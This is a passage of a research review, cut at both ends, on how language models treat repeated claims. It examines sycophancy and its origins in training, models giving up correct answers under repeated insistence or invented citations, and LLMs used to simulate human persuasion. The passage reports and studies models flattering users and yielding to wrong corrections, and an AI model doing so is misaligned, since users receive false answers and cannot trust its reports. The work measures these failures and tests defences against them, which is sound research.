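| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Haiku counted three copies almost as three separate reports. If a claim starts at even odds, one report that is right 65% of the time should raise its probability to 65%. Haiku's weight for the three copies would raise it to about 86%, since

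(0.65 / 0.35)^2.91 ≈ 6.1, and 6.1 / 7.1 ≈ 0.86

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right at δ = 0.3 and 0.6, where the correct weight is hardest to guess, so language models do not necessarily overcount. However, these two models could reason before answering, while Haiku had reasoning switched off, so the contrast may partly reflect how much time each model had to work out the answer. All the models also had the relevant probabilities in the prompt, which people do not have when they scroll through a news feed.

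An instruction to count each source only once helped Haiku when the reports were copies. When the reports were independent, it made Haiku, Opus and Sol less accurate because it led them to discard good evidence. Shao and colleagues therefore judge such an instruction by how much it improves the answers and by whether the model obeys it.

Some errors occur even when a model has the relevant facts about its sources, but in one test a model distinguished a new observation from another copy of a report quite well. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) asked models to choose between two conflicting accounts and varied the reports behind them. In Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed the share of choices by only 2 percentage points, and having another speaker relay it changed the share by about 6. Giving that second speaker a separate piece of evidence changed it by about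 59 points.

The same model could identify the source with the better record 99% of the time, but swapping the two sources' records changed its choices by less than one point. The effect rose to about 26 points when Zhang and colleagues restated the facts about the sources just before the decision, and to 64 points when they organised those facts by source and added a rule for weighing them. An instruction about how to use evidence can evidently affect a model's decision without adding any facts about the sources.

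### Likelihood as a cause

Likelihood could work in models as fluency does in people only if it rose when a statement was repeated and the model treated that rise as a sign of truth. Researchers often measure likelihood with *perplexity*, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it is lower when a text is easier to predict.

If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If repetition raises each probability to 0.5, the perplexity falls to 2. *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (2020) proposed using this measure to detect false claims after giving a model relevant evidence. A true claim should share more words with the evidence and so be easier to predict. In that method, a person treats low perplexity as a sign of truth, but the model does not necessarily do so when it judges the claim.

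Kawada and Kellis come closer to testing likelihood as a cause. They measured the probability a model assigned to each proposed answer to an arithmetic problem before showing it that answer. The models were more likely to adopt wrong answers to which they had assigned a higher probability. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, but other wrong answers of similar size only 6% of the time.

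But the probability of an answer before anyone proposes it is much like a prior belief. Accepting likelier answers more readily is reasonable, and any careful reasoner would do it. Kawada and Kellis describe the change on the log-odds scale, comparing the proposed answer with the correct one:

new log odds = w × old log odds + push from the message

Bayes' theorem gives a model's earlier preferences a weight, w, of 1. If models had a fluency bonus, meaning that they treated likelihood as evidence beyond the belief it already expresses, w should be above 1. Across the nine models' arithmetic answers, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their earlier preferences less weight than Bayes' theorem does. This result does not support a fluency bonus, but it also does not show what happens when repetition raises the likelihood of a statement.

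The formula also shows why diminishing returns are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. If one message shifts the log odds by D and the formula applies afresh to each identical message, the total shift after n messages is

D × (1 + w + w² + … + wⁿ⁻¹)

With w = 0.4, the second message adds 40% as much as the first, and the third adds 16%. The total shift cannot exceed about 1.7 times the first. Each repetition would therefore have less effect than the last, even if the model did not recognise the copies or process the sentence more easily.

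Tran found that asking Qwen2.5-7B again raised the likelihood of its answer but hardly changed P(True). This is more direct evidence against a simple likelihood account, though it involved the model's own answer and not a statement from a feed.

A better test would make a statement easier to predict without repeating it, much as psychologists made sentences easier to read by changing their colour. The prompt could put similarly worded sentences about other bridges before the claim about Slateford. A second test could repeat "It is false that the Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches." A model that judges truth by how likely the wording is might then become more confident in the claim, whereas a model that counts sources should become more confident that it is false.

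### Steering internal states

Researchers can also try to change a model's internal activity while it answers, as Huang and colleagues did for four families of bias in *CogBias*. One family includes "Familiarity & Fluency", their category for the illusory truth effect, but they tested that family only through the order of answer options. Order changed the choice in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B.

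For this family, the researchers ran Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B with pairs of prompts about vivid events that are easy to recall. One prompt said that such events often feel more frequent than they are, and the other warned that ease of recall does not reliably reflect frequency. The average difference in internal activity between the two gave a direction v, which the researchers then subtracted while the model answered:

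h′ = h − αv

Here h is the model's internal activity, h′ is the changed activity, and α sets the strength of the change. The change reduced the measured bias by about 28%. But random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. Directions learned from other families worked almost as well. These results give little reason to think that the researchers had found a specific internal state for ease of recall, let alone one that makes repeated claims seem true.

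*CogBias* puts sycophancy in a separate family of biases that come from training and have no direct human equivalent. The two families needed different strengths of steering, but the researchers measured the family containing sycophancy by how often models picked the first option in a list. Both tests involved the order of options, and neither compared repeated statements with sycophancy.

A signal that researchers can read inside a model may not control the model's answer. Kawada and Kellis found activity in a Llama model that showed whether it had judged a proposed answer valid. Changing that activity barely affected the model's decision, but the corresponding change in a Gemma model did affect its decision.

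### Whether similar behaviour is enough

Some researchers would reply that the mechanism doesn't matter much. Griffin and colleagues propose that language models can be useful models of how people's beliefs change, and Bouleimen and colleagues want simulated social media users to show the same biases as real ones. Neither aim requires a model to feel that a sentence is easy to read. Psychologists identified the illusory truth effect from people's behaviour and still disagree about its cause, so it would be unfair to require a settled mechanism only for models.

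This is a good reply if the aim is to describe what happens or to predict it under conditions that researchers have already tested. A company that knows a second copy will sway its search assistant can remove exact duplicates without knowing why they have that effect. A simulation can also be useful if its ratings rise by the right amount in the situation it is meant to represent.

A model that responds to repetition as people do under one set of conditions may not do so under others, so similar behaviour is a much weaker basis for predicting belief a week later or the effect of a warning. The right remedy also depends on the cause. Better information about sources may help a model that miscounts sources, but a model that defers to its user may need different training. A model that gives the right ratings for a different reason could also mislead psychologists studying why people believe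 repeated claims.

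## What repetition shows about measuring and reducing sycophancy

A model that changes its answer to match a user who keeps saying "100 arches" may do so because its training rewarded agreeing with people. In preference training, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A *preference model* learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

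### How strongly people reward agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used human preference data published by Anthropic to test whether people favoured answers that agreed with them. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points. When the researchers optimised answers to score highly on Claude 2's preference model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

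In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) also graded whether the user's claim deserved agreement, because agreement is only a fault if the user is wrong. In the Anthropic collection, people picked the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on competing models, and 1.5 points in a collection from five countries.

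The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. In the Anthropic data, it was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships. But in Chatbot Arena, it was 23.4 points for the same kind of invalid claims, so some voters seem to reward a model for taking their side when they are wrong. Even if users in the training data are mostly right, a model may learn the simpler rule that agreement earns a reward.

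Developers also use models instead of people as judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained Llama-3.2-3B with automated judges that favoured those values. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than it did after training with judges that played the values down.

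### Yielding before preference training

Preference training can't be the whole explanation, because models often yield before it starts. Developers usually first train a model on example requests with good answers, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, gave three small open models three tests of sycophancy at each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

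The 92% figure slightly overstates how much of the tendency to agree was present before preference training. In one test, the model chooses between two opinions, so a model that ignored the user would still score about 50%. Tülu 3, one of the three models, scored 84.8% before preference training and 92.0% after it. Measured from 50%, it already had 83% of its later tendency to agree, not 92%. Stronger models that had themselves gone through preference training also wrote many of the example answers used in the earlier stage, so human preferences could have influenced that stage indirectly.

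Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 models through 741 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They wrote the model's first verdict on a short moral story themselves, so every checkpoint started from the same answer. They then compared how the models responded when a user stated the opposite opinion and when a user made a neutral remark.

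Most of the models yielded before supervised fine-tuning or preference training began. In OLMo-3 7B, the opposing opinion added 24 percentage points to the flip rate at the end of the first stage of pre-training, and 59 points only 2,000 training steps later, after the developers had introduced data containing instructions. Later training increased yielding in some models and reduced it in others. The neutral remark was an important control because, at the end of the first stage, OLMo-3 abandoned 46% of its verdicts after hearing it.

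The later stages had a clearer effect on *which* answers a model would abandon. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. An opposing opinion raised the chance of a flip from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's chat model, although both came from the same Llama base model. A developer can't safely assume that two models with the same base will change their answers on the same questions.

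In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) reached a partly different conclusion from Huang and Cai. All their base models moved towards an answer suggested in the same prompt as the question. But when a user objected after the model had answered, the three base models they could test this way mostly kept their correct answers, and every chat model gave up more correct answers than its base model did. The difference between the studies may come from the questions, since a model's own correct answer to a factual question is probably harder to dislodge than a moral verdict that a researcher wrote for it.

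### When there is no user to please

A model that picks the number of arches given in two of three documents isn't agreeing with a user, so it doesn't fit Sharma and colleagues' definition of sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Combining this fault and sycophancy in a single score would mislead developers. If they deleted duplicate passages, the score would improve even though the model agreed with users' mistakes as often as before. This is a reason not to widen the term, although both faults give the reader a wrong answer.

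Yao and colleagues' results also suggest that the two faults have different origins. A suggestion in the prompt can change the answers of a base model that has never been trained to please people. Even the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse B, had 50–100% of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. Much of this influence seems to come simply from the answer appearing in the context.

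The distinction is harder to make when the user supplies the documents. If someone pastes in three copies of their own essay about the aqueduct, the copies repeat a claim and also reveal what the user thinks. A researcher could attribute the essay to a stranger and see whether the model resists the claim more. If it does, at least part of the original effect was probably sycophancy.

Notes from an app's memory raise the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a user profile placed just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. A past conversation with a different person also increased it, so the models weren't simply matching the views of the current user.

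### Why resistance alone is a poor goal

A developer could get a flip rate of zero by training a model never to change its answer, but then nobody could correct its mistakes. The flip rate alone doesn't show whether the corrections a model accepts are right or wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right corrections accepted | 90% | 40% |
| Wrong corrections accepted | 60% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.03 | 1.03 |
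| Bias (c) | −0.77 | 0.77 |

Model B is no better than model A at telling right corrections from wrong ones, and it rejects most of the right ones. A test with only wrong corrections would still make B look six times as good as A.

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. Suppose each correction gives the model some level of confidence that the user is right, and the model gives in when that confidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity* is the difference between the model's average confidence after right corrections and after wrong ones, measured in standard deviations. *Bias* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative bias means the model gives in readily, and a positive one means it tends not to.

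If H is the share of right corrections that the model accepts and F is the share of wrong ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, assuming that conviction varies equally in both cases. For model A, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.6) is 0.25, so d′ is 1.03 and c is −0.77. For model B, the two positions are −0.25 and −1.28, so d′ is again 1.03, but c is 0.77.

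Which model is more useful depends on how often its users' corrections are right. If 80 of 100 corrections are right, A ends up with 80 correct answers and B with 50. If only 20 are right, A ends up with 50 and B with 80. A model that accepted 90% of right corrections and only 10% of wrong ones would have a d′ of 2.56 and do better than either A or B, whatever the mix of right and wrong corrections.

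A model can also have a low flip rate because it strongly favors its original answers. Yao and colleagues measured the lead of a model's answer over the suggested one, in log odds, and how much a suggestion reduced that lead. A suggestion that removes 3 units will overturn an answer with a lead of 2 but not one with a lead of 6. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by about two to twenty, usually with little change in accuracy. The chat models therefore changed fewer answers than the base models when the suggestion came with the question, even though the suggestion reduced their lead by at least as much. The larger lead would also make their mistakes harder to correct.

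### Testing right and wrong users

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) used these measures on seven models. They selected questions that each model answered consistently, and had a scripted user push a wrong answer where the model was right and the right answer where it was wrong. In one version, the user repeated "No, the answer is [answer]" for up to five turns. The table shows how five of the models responded.

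| Model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 21% | 83% | 1.72 | −0.07 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25% | 83% | 1.61 | −0.13 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 69% | 92% | 0.87 | −0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93% | 96% | 0.25 | −1.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99% | – | – |

Llama gave in so often that its sensitivity and bias can't be estimated reliably. Instability alone doesn't explain how often it gave in, because it changed only 4% of its right answers when the user asked it to double-check.

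Another version of the test used plain disagreement for up to three turns, with messages such as "That's wrong" and a request to change the answer. GPT-6 Luna then accepted 4% of wrong answers and 46% of right ones. Its d′ was 1.64, almost the same as with the repeated message, but its c was 0.92, compared with −0.13 for the repeated message. The repeated message made the model much more likely to give in but hardly changed how well it told right answers from wrong ones. Repetition may not be the only reason, since the wording and the number of turns also differed.

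In 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and whether the user was right, the model was most likely to give in at the first turn, counting at each turn only the conversations where it hadn't already given in. This matches the earlier evidence that the first objection has most of the effect, though again the conversations where the model is most easily moved drop out first.

Basta and colleagues tested stronger wording separately, in conversations with a single objection, so the dropouts can't explain those results. Four people had rated how much pressure each message applied. For GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro, each extra point on the rating scale roughly halved the odds of giving in. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two models rarely gave in under some kinds of pressure. Only Ministral 3 14B clearly gave in more to stronger messages.

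Unsupported references had more influence than forceful language. When the user said that a named textbook settled the matter, five of the seven models were more likely to give in than when the user simply disagreed, and four became worse at telling right corrections from wrong ones. The textbooks were invented whenever the user was wrong, and the models could not look them up.

### Prompts and training that increase resistance

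Basta and colleagues also told models to treat insistence as a reason to check an answer but not a reason to change it. They compared this evidence rule with a short warning not to simply agree with the user. The table shows the results when the user repeated the same answer to GPT-6 Luna.

| Instruction | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 83% | 1.61 | −0.13 |
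| Short warning | 15% | 77% | 1.77 | 0.16 |
| Evidence rule | 7% | 52% | 1.52 | 0.72 |

The evidence rule cut wrong concessions by almost three quarters, but it also made the model reject many more right answers, and the model's sensitivity (d′) didn't improve. Flip rate counts only the wrong concessions, so it makes the rule look more successful than it was. The short warning gave the highest d′ of the three conditions, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Llama improved more clearly with the evidence rule, partly because it had been accepting nearly everything.

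Huang and colleagues, whose earlier tests put models through four turns of persuasion, also fine-tuned five models, each on 400 cases in which models had given up a correct answer. The training taught the models to recognise persuasive tactics and keep the answer. For comparison, they tried a prompt that told models without this fine-tuning to maintain correct answers. The table shows *robustness*, which is 100% minus the share of questions on which persuasion made a model abandon a correct answer.

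| Model | No defence | Prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

The prompt alone produced most of GPT-4o-mini's improvement, and it worked much better than fine-tuning for both Llama models. The comparison between models isn't quite fair, because the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the others with a method that adjusts fewer weights. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), the published version of this work, calls the fine-tuning exploratory.

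In these conversations, the user always argued for a false answer. A model could therefore score 98.6% by having excellent judgment or by rejecting nearly every claim. If GPT-4o-mini accepted 1.4% of wrong claims and 80% of right ones, its d′ would be about 3.0. If it accepted only 5% of right ones, its d′ would be about 0.55.

When Huang and colleagues asked models for a confidence score with each answer, robustness, or how well the models stood by what they knew, fell in 9 of 15 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4o-mini's fell by 22 percentage points on average. But Mistral 7B became more robust on general knowledge and medical questions. After fine-tuning, the two Llama models were also more robust with the confidence question than without it, reaching 17.3% and 30.5%.

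Training would need to include examples in which the user is right to improve models' judgment as well as their resistance. Basta and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues that trains models to balance resisting and accepting persuasion. They note that such work reports the two rates separately, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has better judgment or is just more reluctant to change its answers. They also cite a study in which asking models to reason or reflect reduced wrong concessions only by also making the models resist valid corrections.

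Some existing models are less likely to give up an answer when they are more certain of it. Yao and colleagues had a user reply "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option. Most of the chat models gave up their most certain answers almost as readily as their least certain ones, but Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up nearly all of its least certain answers and only about a quarter of its most certain. Qwen's pattern is closer to sensible behaviour than resisting everyone equally, although certainty isn't the same as accuracy.

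A developer could also train a model to respond to a third identical objection as it would to the first, much as Schuster and colleagues trained a model to discount copied tables. The training examples would have to include correct objections, or the model might learn to ignore anyone who persists.

### Yielding in agents

Models that work as agents often receive feedback as they carry out a task over many steps. Jittham (2026) argues in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* that these extra rounds of feedback make sycophancy worse. Six models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They changed between 4% and 11% of their answers when a user asked "Are you sure?" and between 15.5% and 34% when the user contradicted them. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points after a contradiction.

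This is weak evidence about agents. The experiment used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gave them no tools or extended tasks. The user contradicted them only once, so the experiment can't show whether pressure builds up over many rounds. The published numbers are also inconsistent. The models abandoned right answers in 19.4% of trials and corrected wrong ones in 6.1%, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points.

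Basta and colleagues tested actions more directly, by having models play customer-support agents that could change an account's email address only after the system had confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never broke this rule, including Llama, which had accepted almost every wrong answer in the other test. Repeating the demand caused no violations in 1,260 conversations without valid confirmation. The agents had a written rule and were told clearly whether the user had passed the check. A model arguing about the number of arches on a bridge usually has neither, so a model's flip rate on questions may be a poor guide to how it acts under a clear policy.

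### A fair test of repetition

A fair test of repeated assertion needs the user to be right in some conversations and wrong in others, with the same wording in both. Basta and colleagues had to use different questions for the two cases, because a model can't consistently give both a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The questions it gets wrong may be harder, which could affect how readily it changes its answer. Huang and Cai's method of writing the model's first answer avoids this problem, since the researcher can use "eight arches" in one conversation and "100" in another. But the model might be more likely to keep an answer it produced itself than one written for it, so it would be worth testing both kinds.

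The test should also vary how many times the user objects, with a separate group of conversations for each number of objections and a matched control with the same number of neutral turns. Researchers could then calculate d′ and c for each number of objections and see which changes.

A scripted user insists just as much when wrong as when right, so repetition in such a test is no evidence of who is right. If c falls with each assertion while d′ stays the same, the model is giving in to insistence. If d′ rises, the objections may be prompting it to check its work, and the control would show whether a neutral request has the same effect. Outside the test, giving some weight to insistence could be reasonable, as with the witness who stands by "six arches".

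Small changes will be hard to detect without many questions. Basta and colleagues used up to 150 right answers and 150 wrong ones per model, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Luna's d′ under repetition still ran from 1.30 to 1.99. A second or third assertion could easily have an effect smaller than the width of that interval.

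## Language models as stand-ins for people in persuasion research

Detecting a small effect of repetition takes thousands of trials, which cost far less with a model than with people. Some researchers therefore use simulated participants even when they want to study people. Griffin and colleagues put 1,000 simulated participants through their illusory truth experiment for about $200, while the human version cost a few thousand dollars. Simulations are also quick, and they avoid an ethical problem, since showing people a false claim five times may leave some of them believing it. Griffin and colleagues compare language models to mice in drug research, which are useful despite their differences from people.

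Other researchers hope to go further and simulate small minorities, people from the past, and respondents who never tire of long questionnaires, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) report in *This human study did not involve human subjects*.

To replace people in a study of persuasion, a language model has to match the direction, size, spread and timing of their belief change. If seeing a false post five times makes people believe it more, simulated people should also believe it more, and by about as much. Some simulated people should change far more than others, and a few should become more doubtful. Most of the increase in belief should come from the early showings, and some of it should remain a week later.

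### Populist news and GPT-3

Griffin and colleagues' second experiment was an early test of the first three. It copied a study in which Bos and colleagues showed 7,286 people in 15 countries a mock news article predicting a fall in purchasing power. One version was neutral, and the others blamed politicians, immigrants or both. Readers then rated, on a scale of one to seven, how much they agreed with the prediction and how willing they were to act on it, for example by sharing the article.

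GPT-3 received a partly completed survey for each of 2,153 simulated readers. The survey included the reader's country, age, gender, education and politics, three answers about whether life had treated the reader unfairly, and one of the four articles. GPT-3 then filled in a rating.

| | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in agreement when the article blames politicians | +0.08 | +0.48 |
| Change in agreement when it blames immigrants | −0.12 | −0.93 |
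| Change in willingness to act when it blames politicians | +0.04 | +0.46 |
| Change in willingness to act when it blames immigrants | −0.24 | −1.09 |
| Standard deviation of agreement | 1.37 | 0.72 |
| Standard deviation of willingness to act | 1.76 | 0.82 |

Bos and colleagues expected either kind of blame to make the article more convincing, but blaming immigrants made it less convincing. GPT-3 reproduced this unexpected result. The human results came out in 2020, so GPT-3 may have been trained on them, but the match is still impressive.

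The size of the effect was badly wrong, though. Blaming immigrants lowered agreement nearly eight times as much in GPT-3 as in people. Because GPT-3's ratings also had only about half the spread, the mismatch is even larger in standard deviations:

People: 0.118 / 1.37 ≈ 0.09

GPT-3: 0.927 / 0.72 ≈ 1.29

The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of this figure, so a researcher who used the GPT-3 result to plan a human study would recruit only about 1/220 of the people needed.

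GPT-3 also failed to reproduce which readers were most susceptible. Among people, both kinds of blame did more to increase willingness to act in those who felt unfairly treated. GPT-3's simulated readers did not show this pattern, although those who felt unfairly treated agreed more with every version, so the model did use the answers about unfair treatment. Griffin and colleagues suspect the cause was their method of drawing each simulated reader's traits independently, which left out any link between feeling unfairly treated and particular politics that may exist in real people.

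### Agreement with people who changed their minds

Much newer models also do poorly at picking out the arguments that persuade people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters mark the replies that change their minds. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models played the poster and judged whether each reply had changed "their" view.

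Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching judgments and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Half the replies had succeeded, so pₑ is 0.5 regardless of how many a model accepts. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, so the models matched the posters on about 54% to 59% of replies.

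Some of this failure is probably unavoidable. The models saw the post but knew nothing else about its author, and the study did not test how well another person would have guessed. The labels are also noisy, because they count a poster as unpersuaded if a reply persuaded them only after further discussion. Still, the models agreed with one another more than with the posters (kappa between 0.19 and 0.55), so they seem to share a way of judging arguments that differs from people's. For example, posters were more likely to accept replies that introduced new vocabulary, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post's wording.

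The prompt also had a huge effect on how persuadable some models seemed. When Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite played the poster, it wrongly rejected 8.0% of all the replies and wrongly accepted 37.6%, so it accepted

50 − 8.0 + 37.6 = 79.6%

When the prompt instead asked the model to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, the same calculation gives 20.4%. The model's total error rate was nearly the same under both prompts (45.6% and 46.8%). A small change to the prompt could make the same model simulate a gullible audience or a stubborn one, and neither would resemble the posters much.

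All eight models accepted fewer replies as observers than when playing the poster. Chen and colleagues suggest that playing the poster makes models more sycophantic, because the argument is then in a user's message addressed to the model.

### Belief during a conversation

A before-and-after comparison can't show when in a conversation people change their minds. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and asked them how much they agreed with the claim after each GPT-5 message. The participants fell into two groups of similar size. One group's views barely moved, while the other's changed a lot early on and then drifted partly back.

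Moore and colleagues compared these people with three kinds of simulated participant. The first was a language model told to play a person, and the second also had a list of related beliefs in its prompt. The third kept its beliefs outside the language model, in a *Bayesian network*, which stores a probability for the claim and for a few beliefs connected to it. A language model split each of the persuader's messages into arguments and estimated which beliefs each argument affected and how strongly. A fixed rule then updated the probabilities, and the language model wrote a reply to fit them.

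GPT-5.4 rated 50 conversations of each kind from 0 to 100 for how human they looked. Real people's conversations averaged 80.0, the Bayesian network's 81.3, and the two prompted models' 64.7 and 64.2. Since real people's conversations scored no higher than the network's, the score evidently measures how well a conversation matches what GPT-5.4 classes as human, which may differ from how people behave.

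The network had a much smaller advantage in a stricter test. Moore and colleagues started each simulated participant with a real person's beliefs on one topic and measured how far its later beliefs were from those of real people who had started with similar beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for both prompted models. Using one real person to predict another was no more accurate, with an error of 0.151.

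The biggest difference appeared when the persuader offered no arguments. In one condition, it repeated the same assertion to the simulated person in each of four turns, sending only "This proposition is true", or "false" if it was arguing against the claim, followed by the claim. This moved the prompted models more than GPT-5's arguments did, by 0.076 and 0.098 on the same scale, but moved the Bayesian network less, by 0.069. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments changed a prompted model's belief by 0.003, and the bare assertion changed it by 0.89.

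People never saw GPT-5's arguments, so we don't know how much the arguments would have persuaded them. But it would be strange if four repetitions of one sentence convinced people more than those arguments, and a company that tested slogans on simulated people like these could easily conclude that there is no point in giving reasons.

### Changes of position without a debate

Simulated people can also seem to persuade one another when no persuasion has taken place. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models the profiles of 640 fictional Koreans and asked them eight policy questions. The models' answers differed from those in national surveys by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, and varied far too little. When OpenAI's GPT-6-sol chose two favourite options from a longer list for each simulated person, two simulated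 people of the same sex, age, education and region had the same pair 46% to 47% of the time. Two real people picked the same pair 4% to 8% of the time.

Jang and colleagues then put the simulated citizens in groups of six, usually with three on each side, for three rounds of debate. In private surveys, 41% to 50% of the citizens changed sides, depending on the model. In a matched control where each citizen saw only its own earlier speeches, 39% to 44% changed sides, and in five of the six models the groups ended up with nearly the same balance of opinion as after the debates. Most of the apparent persuasion would therefore have happened even if the citizens had not heard each other.

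Adding one line to the first speaking prompt, reminding each simulated citizen which side it had chosen in the survey, cut the share who changed sides from 48% to 0% in GPT-6-sol and from 40–49% to 1–15% in the other five models. The reminder seems to work through the speeches that follow it. In a related test with GPT-6-sol, citizens first argued for a side the researchers had assigned them, and none later changed sides. When the researchers hid a citizen's own speeches before the final survey, 47% changed sides. Hiding an ally's speeches made no difference. Jang and colleagues can't tell whether the model was being consistent with itself or treating the reminder as an instruction.

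The label on an argument also mattered a lot. Jang and colleagues had GPT-6-sol play citizens and gave it arguments against their current views. When the prompt presented the argument as the citizen's own last speech, 93% of the simulated citizens switched sides. With no label, 75% switched, and the share fell to 34% when the argument was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. A simulated social media user could therefore react very differently to a post it has shared than to one shared by someone else. This may matter for Bouleimen and colleagues' feeds, where the model's own reposts stayed in the context.

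Jang and colleagues also compared their simulation with a real deliberation. In 2017, a panel of South Koreans discussed whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 simulated citizens from real first-round survey records and took them through a short version of the process. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

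| | First survey | After reading both sides' case | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The real panel's overall opinion barely moved during the discussion, while GPT-6-luna's and Qwen's fell by about 18 points. All six models ended with a majority against the reactors, even though all six answered correctly, when asked directly, that the real panel had favoured them. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the real panel had three days with experts and moderators, while the simulated citizens had two short summaries and three rounds of speeches. But this doesn't explain the mismatch in the first column, which shows opinions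 before the discussion, when the models should have matched the survey.

Simulations may be more accurate when the models are given people's starting opinions. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulated changes of belief were statistically indistinguishable from human ones only when the models had realistic starting opinions, and that demographic and personality traits were not enough. Jang and colleagues tried something similar by telling the simulated citizens their real counterparts' first answers. The final percentages moved closer to the panel's, but mainly because the models took the side they were told. When a simulated citizen had just chosen the opposite side, it ended on the side it was told in 88% to 100% of cases. A simulation given people's first answers already has most of the final result, so a close match at the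 end is weak evidence that it changes its views as people do.

### Eight weeks of argument

To test timing, researchers need to know what repetition does to people over weeks. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide a useful benchmark in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some users to a version that argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others kept the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the topic.

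Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and a single conversation shifted them by 0.36. If agreeing with a payment of $1,500 a month counts as a vote for it, these are shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. The experiment resembles the slow campaigns that some simulations are meant to represent, but it doesn't test the illusory truth effect, because the chatbot argued for its side.

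One reason for the small effect is that 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the message, although Velez and colleagues had chosen a topic that comes up often and added features to steer people towards it. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side by 51 percentage points. If the message had no effect on anyone else, the effect on those it reached was about

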